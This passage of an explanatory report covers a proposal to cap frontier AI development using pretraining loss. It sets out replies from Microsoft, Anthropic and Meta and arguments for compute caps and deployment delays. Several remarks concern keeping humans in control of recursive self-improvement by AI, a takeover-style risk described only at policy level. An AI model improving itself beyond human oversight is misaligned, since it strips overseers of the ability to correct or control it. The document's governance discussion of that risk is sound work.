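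Stein-Perlman also argues that a capability limit would be risky even if capability could be measured perfectly. While a company waits at the limit, its researchers keep finding better algorithms, and this accumulated progress could produce a sudden jump in capability if the agreement collapses or someone steals the research. He would prefer to cap the compute that companies use, or to impose delays before they deploy new models. These delays resemble the waiting period that Amodei wants before new models help build their successors. A compute cap slows research as well as the final training run, because researchers need compute for their experiments. But researchers would still learn to do more with each operation, which is the weakness that Tenobrus identified.

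### Replies from other developers

Microsoft was the first to respond with a number. On 23 November Suleyman gave the proposal his full support and, with OpenAI's permission, published Microsoft's result on OpenAI's test set. IT之家's *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议* reports that Microsoft's base model, MAI-2 Base, had a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Suleyman also promised to share further pretraining progress on a test set that the two companies would jointly keep out of training. This is the best evidence so far that companies can compare losses, but Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and already had technical information about its models, so a direct competitor might be less willing to take part.

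A common limit would also affect companies unequally. If the limit were 0.70, a company at 0.76 would have 0.06 left, while Microsoft would have about twice as much. The leader would have to stop first and let the others catch up. OpenAI might accept that, but only if nobody overtook it. International Business Times names Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit as rivals that would have to agree. Hindustan Times adds the developers of open-weight models, who could publish a model beyond the limit for anyone to use.

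Around the same time, Alexandr Wang of Meta called for urgent progress on safety, alignment and security. He wrote that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development 'Limits'*. Wang's worry is similar to Pachocki's, but these remarks are not an endorsement of Pachocki's measure.

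Mowshowitz urged Anthropic on 30 November to publish its own figures or explain why perplexity was a poor measure. He complained that the company had said it preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative. Anthropic's chief scientist replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's pretraining loss curve, which falls over time as OpenAI's does, and said he was eager to work on shared measures.

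Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. He stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. He thinks the main purpose of a limit is to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight. A model could become much better at AI research through reinforcement learning alone, with no change in its pretraining loss.
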